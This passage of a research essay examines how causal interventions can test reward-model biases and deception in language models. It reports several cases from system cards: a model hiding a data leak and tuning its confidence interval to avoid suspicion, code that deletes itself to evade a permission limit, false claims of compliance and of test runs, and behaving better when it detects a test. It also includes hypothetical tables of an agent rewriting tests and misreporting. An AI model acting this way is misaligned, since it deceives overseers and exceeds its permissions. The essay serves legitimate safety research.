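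Fein and colleagues also found that reward scores correlate slightly with which language model's style an answer resembles. They measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with a panel of others, then correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They judge that removing one direction can't fix this bias, because style is entangled with content. Their evidence for the bias is only correlational, and a language model with a distinctive style may also write better answers. Rewriting the same answer in several styles would separate the effect of style from that of quality.

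The corrections did little harm elsewhere. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, from 70.1% with no correction to 69.3%. A bias that is clear in constructed pairs can also make little difference to which answer a reward model chooses. Fein and colleagues had the reward models choose the best of 64 answers to each GSM8K question. Removing the length direction nearly eliminated the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question, but raised the accuracy of the chosen answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

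### A proposal for rare cases

Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, suggests that reward models have specialised circuits for rare kinds of input, and that policies exploit these circuits because the circuits received little training. Liu proposes finding neurons that are more active on rare inputs, grouping those that activate together, and using activation patching to confirm that they affect the score. Developers would then add training examples that activate the weak circuits, or penalise circuits whose activity varies too much.

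This is a position paper without experiments. It relies on earlier findings that language models process rare words with specialised but widely distributed sets of neurons, and these findings may not carry over to rare preferences. The paper also states an upper bound on the error for rare inputs without proving it. A first test would be to patch the proposed circuits on rare and common pairs. If Liu is right, patching should have a much larger effect on the rare pairs, and the reward model should make more mistakes where it relies on these circuits.

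### From a flaw to an exploit

A policy may not exploit a flaw in its reward model, even a well-established one. It learns the exploit only if it produces answers that trigger the flaw during training and the extra reward outweighs whatever those answers lose in other ways. Khalifa and colleagues trained models directly on a reward with obvious loopholes, and most of the models never learned to use them. A policy may also discover a flaw that no researcher thought to test.

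A direct test would be to train one policy on the original reward model and another on the corrected version, from the same starting point, and compare how often each shows the suspected behaviour. Nadaf leaves a similar experiment for future work, and Fein and colleagues did not examine how policies acquire the biases.

*IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from behaviour, then uses an SAE to divide the reconstructed score into contributions from individual features. These contributions are another form of linear attribution, so confirming them would require patching. Even then, patching would explain only the reconstructed score. Showing that the same features drive the policy's behaviour would require an intervention on the policy.

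## What causal tests can say about deception

A model that exploits a flawed reward may do it in plain view. It may also hide what it did, which is harder for developers to deal with, because they rely on the model's own reports to learn what happened. Whether a model has deceived someone sounds like a question about its intentions, but a functional definition makes it testable. On this definition, a model deceives an observer when three things are true:

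1. It represents something as false or disallowed.
2. It produces output that leads the observer to believe otherwise.
3. It produces this output because of the effect it expects on the observer.

In this definition, "expects" means only that the model's internal state encodes a prediction of what the observer will conclude and that the output depends on this prediction, so the model doesn't have to be conscious.

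Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, and one test still fails.

| What the agent does | Represents it as false or disallowed | Misleads the user | Does so because of the expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the log and reports that all tests pass (error) | No | Yes | No |
| Writes "all tests pass" because training rewarded reports that end this way (shortcut) | Possibly | Yes | No |
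| Rewrites the failing test and says so (open cheating) | Yes | No | No |
| Rewrites the failing test and reports that all tests pass, so that the user won't look (deception) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model can write the same sentence because of an error, a shortcut or deception. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code execution tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflicting result. Gradient-based estimates of which SAE features led to the answer suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this outweighed the tool's output. Internal signs of deception appeared only as the model wrote the answer, so the researchers think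 it registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

### What each part requires of an intervention

To test whether a model represents a claim as false, a researcher needs two runs that differ in whether the claim is true. If the model does, swapping the relevant activations between the runs should change the misleading claim and anything else that depends on the fact, such as whether an agent keeps working on a bug.

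A readout of a model's activations can't establish deception. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found SAE features that clearly separate truthful instructions from deceptive ones. The most responsive features at layer 16 were active almost only under truthful instructions, and those at layer 32 almost only under deceptive ones. But these features may track the instruction to lie, and a model that follows such an instruction isn't deceiving the person who gave it.

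Whether the output misleads anyone depends on what readers come to believe, so it has to be tested outside the network. The researcher can show some readers the original report and others a corrected one, then compare their beliefs. Without this step, a study can end up counting other behavior as deception. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) counted a response as non-deceptive if the model revealed a secret key and as deceptive otherwise. It then collected 112 "deception features" that flipped the result when steered. But a model that says it can't share the key is withholding information without misleading anyone. Some of those features may control refusal, secrecy, or the ability to recall the key.

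The last part is the hardest to test because the researcher has to change what the model expects the observer to conclude without changing the task or the facts. If the output stays the same, that expectation probably didn't cause it.

### A model that disguises its work for a reviewer

Suppose a model has to estimate a quantity and copies the answer from a file it was told not to use. If the prompt also states that a reviewer will check the working, the model invents a derivation in 70% of attempts. If the prompt instead states that a reviewer will delete the working, the model invents one in 10% of attempts and admits using the file in the rest.

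The researcher uses the "check" prompt as the clean run and finds a few directions in its activations that separate it from the "delete" prompt. Replacing the activations' components along those directions with the values from the "delete" run lowers the rate of invented derivations from 70% to 25%. A control patch from another "check" prompt lowers it only to 68%.

The NIE is therefore 45 points out of a total effect of 60, and little of it comes from disruption caused by patching. This is good evidence that the directions carry most of the effect that the reviewer's presence has on the disguise. It doesn't show that the model is trying to mislead the reviewer. The model might write out a derivation for anyone who checks its working, or the word "check" might signal an exam and change its behaviour in many ways. Two further prompts would distinguish between these explanations.

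| Explanation | The reviewer has already seen that the model opened the file | The task is a test, but nobody will read the working |
|---|---|---|
| The model disguises its work to mislead the reviewer | Few invented derivations | Few |
| The model writes a derivation for any reviewer | Many | Few |
| The model writes derivations in any exam | Many | Many |

If the model stops using invented derivations as a disguise when the reviewer already knows about the file, the researcher can swap the information about what the reviewer knows between runs. A drop in invented derivations would then show that the output depends on the model's representation of the reviewer's knowledge.

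Even then, the model may have learned only a narrow rule, such as admitting to using a file whenever the prompt mentions an access log. Researchers could test for this by having the reviewer find out in new ways. If, across many unfamiliar cases, the model disguises its use of the file only when the reviewer doesn't know about it, I see little functional difference between the rule and an expectation about what the reviewer will believe.

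### What Anthropic observed in Claude Mythos Preview

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes an unusually detailed search for such behaviour inside a leading model. The researchers used SAE features and an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words. They studied several early versions of the model, so the behaviour may not be typical of the final version.

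The two cases closest to deception came from internal coding sessions. In one, the model was not supposed to read certain database records, but it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer to its task. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests the leak was accidental. The model then submitted the leaked value without disclosing the leak, and widened its confidence interval to make the result look "tight but not implausibly tight". During this step, features related to avoiding suspicion and to strategic manipulation were active.

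In the other case, the model got around a limit on its permissions with code that deleted itself after running. The model wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic considers technically plausible. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active here too, and the verbalizer's output described a cleanup to avoid detection. Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

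The database case is the stronger one, mainly because the model wrote down its reason for widening the interval. The features are weaker evidence, since "strategic manipulation" was also active when the model searched its file system for grading criteria, which doesn't mislead anyone. A causal test would fix these features at the values they had in a run where the model worked out the same answer honestly, and check whether the interval narrows.

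Anthropic also looked for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model represents its situation as a test. It appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, usually without being mentioned in the text, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. It appeared in seven of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions. A model that behaved well only during tests would give its evaluators a false impression, though recognising a test isn't itself deceptive.

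Some training transcripts showed a similar awareness of being graded. The model was told not to use macros, but it used them anyway and added an unused variable stating that it hadn't. The verbalizer described this as a trick aimed at a checker, though the model's text never mentioned one. Anthropic says it did not test whether this awareness affected the output.

### What changed under intervention

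The interventions in the April card targeted other representations.

| Representation | Change | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe and risky code" feature | Strengthened | Less searching for credentials, because the model more often refused |
| "Unsafe and risky code" feature | Weakened | Less searching, because the model kept to ordinary methods |
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" | Strengthened | Less deliberation and more destructive actions |
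| Careful personas, such as "perfectionist" | Strengthened | More deliberation and fewer destructive actions |
| Evaluation awareness | Weakened | More misaligned behaviour, chiefly cooperation with misuse |
| Concealment and strategic manipulation | No test reported | Unknown |

The result for risky code shows that testing only one steering strength can be misleading, since a researcher might conclude that the feature prevents credential searches after trying only the stronger one, or that it causes them after trying only the weaker one. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the action and its wrongness, so a small increase can make the action more salient while a large one triggers refusal. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the misbehaviour.

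The researchers built three evaluation-awareness directions from matched prompts about recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They subtracted each direction at every layer. As controls, they used directions from unrelated pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Weakening evaluation awareness raised deception scores only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Overall misalignment stayed below that of two earlier, unsteered Claude models.

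So some of the model's good behaviour in audits depends on these directions, but that need not mean it behaves worse when nobody is testing it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes another explanation for a similar result in that earlier model: considering whether a request is a test may help the model recognise misuse, including in real use. He says this shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to weaken the same directions on realistic harmful requests. If the directions are active there and refusals fall as much as they did in the audits, the audits are a fair guide to behaviour in deployment.

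### What later system cards add

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports a causal test of grader awareness. The researchers subtracted three grader-awareness directions in coding environments where they thought the model was most likely to exploit a grader. The model then became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, and fell most when they subtracted the most specific direction. The content of its solutions changed much less than their presentation.

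This comes closer to the third part of the definition, because the output depends on a representation of an observer. But flagging a judgement call isn't deceptive, and the experiment didn't test whether the model represented any of its claims as false. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't steer *towards* grader awareness to see whether exploits would increase. Making the prompts look more like real use also reduced the three habits but lowered grader awareness only modestly, so other causes must contribute. These experiments used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

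Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, again uses readouts in its section on model internals. In one example, an early version compared two strategies for a browser game and reported that one won decisively "in my runs", although the model had no way to run code. Readouts of its activations at those words described it as inventing the experiment.

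If the descriptions are right, the model represented the claim as false, and the claim would mislead a user who believed it. We lack evidence about why the model made the claim. The model might have aimed to make the user trust the code, or it might have learned to end such reports with test results. Anthropic does not consider these cases signs of significant misalignment. They came mostly from transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

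### Editing what a model represents

The descriptions in the later cards come from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe in their paper. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the activation reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original activation closely. The Claude NLAs reproduced 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

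Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true, so the researchers tested some explanations by editing them. They reconstructed an activation from the original text and another from the edited text, and called the difference Δ. They then steered the model with it:

new activation = h + α × (size of h) × Δ / (size of Δ)

In the first test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It normally chose "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the explanation to mouse-related ones and used the edited explanation to steer the model, which then rhymed with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

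The second test is closer to reward hacking. A user asked for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token near the end of the formula, and steered at that token alone. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did without steering, and more often than when steered in a random direction. Since the edit didn't name any number, it probably changed something the model uses to choose its answer.

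This shows that the model is sensitive to a represented reward, but it doesn't show deception, because the model disobeyed the user openly and made no false claim. The behaviour also changed with the size of the reward and apparently didn't replicate on the public version of the model. Δ comes from edited text, so it may produce a state the model never otherwise reaches. An ordinary patch could check the result, using a real activation for the same token from a formula that rewards odd numbers.

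### Behaviour that nobody suspects

In every patching experiment so far, someone first suspected that the model might respond to an editable test file or a reviewer, then wrote two prompts that differed in that respect. Researchers can't write such a pair for a behaviour nobody has imagined.

The best response is to use unsupervised tools to raise suspicions, then test those suspicions causally. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, NLA explanations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had been left in the original language. In the June card, a probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a model that had copied a reference solution and omitted the copying from its report.

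*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) introduced a harder test. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the version of the model they audited was first trained on invented documents about 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases while concealing why. An auditor succeeds by discovering that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

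Earlier auditing agents had relied on access to the training data, but agents that could only talk to the model and read NLA explanations sometimes succeeded without it. They typically noticed a habit of the model's, such as adding chocolate, and found NLA explanations that connected it to known reward-model biases. SAEs trained on the same general data did not reliably help.

This result is encouraging for finding leads, but the agents knew something was wrong because their instructions asked for the root cause of the model's misalignment. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. It mainly helped them connect habits they had already noticed, which is less useful when a model looks normal.

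### Labels that may be wrong

A feature can stay inactive during behavior that fits its label, or activate during behavior that doesn't. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined public SAE features while a model lied in a strategy game. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Claude Mythos Preview, emptying some files activated a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing, even though this was a valid solution after a bug had removed the model's tool for deleting them.

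NLA explanations have a similar weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations often contain made-up details about the text, though general themes and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable. These findings cover claims about the text, which a reader can verify, but claims about what the model believes are harder to check.

A label becomes more credible if it correctly predicts the results of several manipulations. The researchers tried this with evaluation awareness. NLA explanations mentioned it more often on tests than in real use. Mentions of it rose and fell when the researchers steered the model towards or away from it, and tended to decline when they rewrote test prompts to look realistic. A label for deception should pass similar tests, including tests on cases where the model says something false by mistake or in a story.

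Agreement between tools is weaker evidence if the tools share blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about evaluators that come largely from the same model family as the model they assess. The concern also applies to NLAs, because both halves begin as copies of the model and other Claude models often grade the explanations.

### From a mechanism to a goal

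A correct account of how a model hides something may not reveal why it does so. A model that conceals a copied answer might do so to earn a higher score, please the user or avoid a penalty, and the same features could serve all of these goals. The model may also have no general goal. When Anthropic studied how training had changed misbehaviour in Claude Mythos Preview, it had trouble tracing the changes to particular internal representations, but had more success tracing them to training examples that had reinforced closely related actions.

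The best reply is that a goal and a set of habits would lead to different behaviour in new circumstances. If a model aims at whatever reward models prefer, it should stop adding chocolate to recipes once it is convinced that they now dislike chocolate, whereas a fixed habit would persist. The five biases left out of training provide another test, since there is no particular reason to expect a model with 47 separate habits to show them. An internal test would swap the model's representation of what reward models prefer and check whether many behaviours change together.

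Causal tests can rule out goals that predict the wrong behaviour, but several goals may still fit the results. A model whose goal is a high score will act the same as one whose goal is to please its reviewer until the two goals conflict, so the most useful tests create that conflict.

### When a test finds nothing

Failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none, because the search can fail for many ordinary reasons. The tool may not represent the concept. In June, Anthropic could not detect grader awareness with SAEs, although NLAs and probes did detect it. The tool may also be applied to the wrong layer. In the model with the hidden objective, NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not mention reward models, while those trained on a layer just before the midpoint did. A patch can also have no effect because a redundant mechanism takes over.

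Sampling can also miss relevant behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript. This method found less evaluation awareness than Opus 4.6 had stated openly in a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, because most of the sampled tokens came from other parts of a long answer. Rare behaviour may not appear in the sampled runs at all. If a model deceives someone in one run out of 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 runs will contain no example.

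How much a negative result should reassure an auditor depends on how often the test detects deception when it is present. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model deceives its users in some situation, and the test never gives false alarms. A negative result lowers that chance only to about 11% if the test detects half of deceptive models, but to about 1% if it detects 95% of them.

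Auditors can estimate that detection rate by running the test on models they have deliberately trained to deceive, like the one with the hidden objective. The estimate will probably be too high for models that learned to deceive without anyone intending it, because narrow training can leave unusually visible traces in a model's activations.
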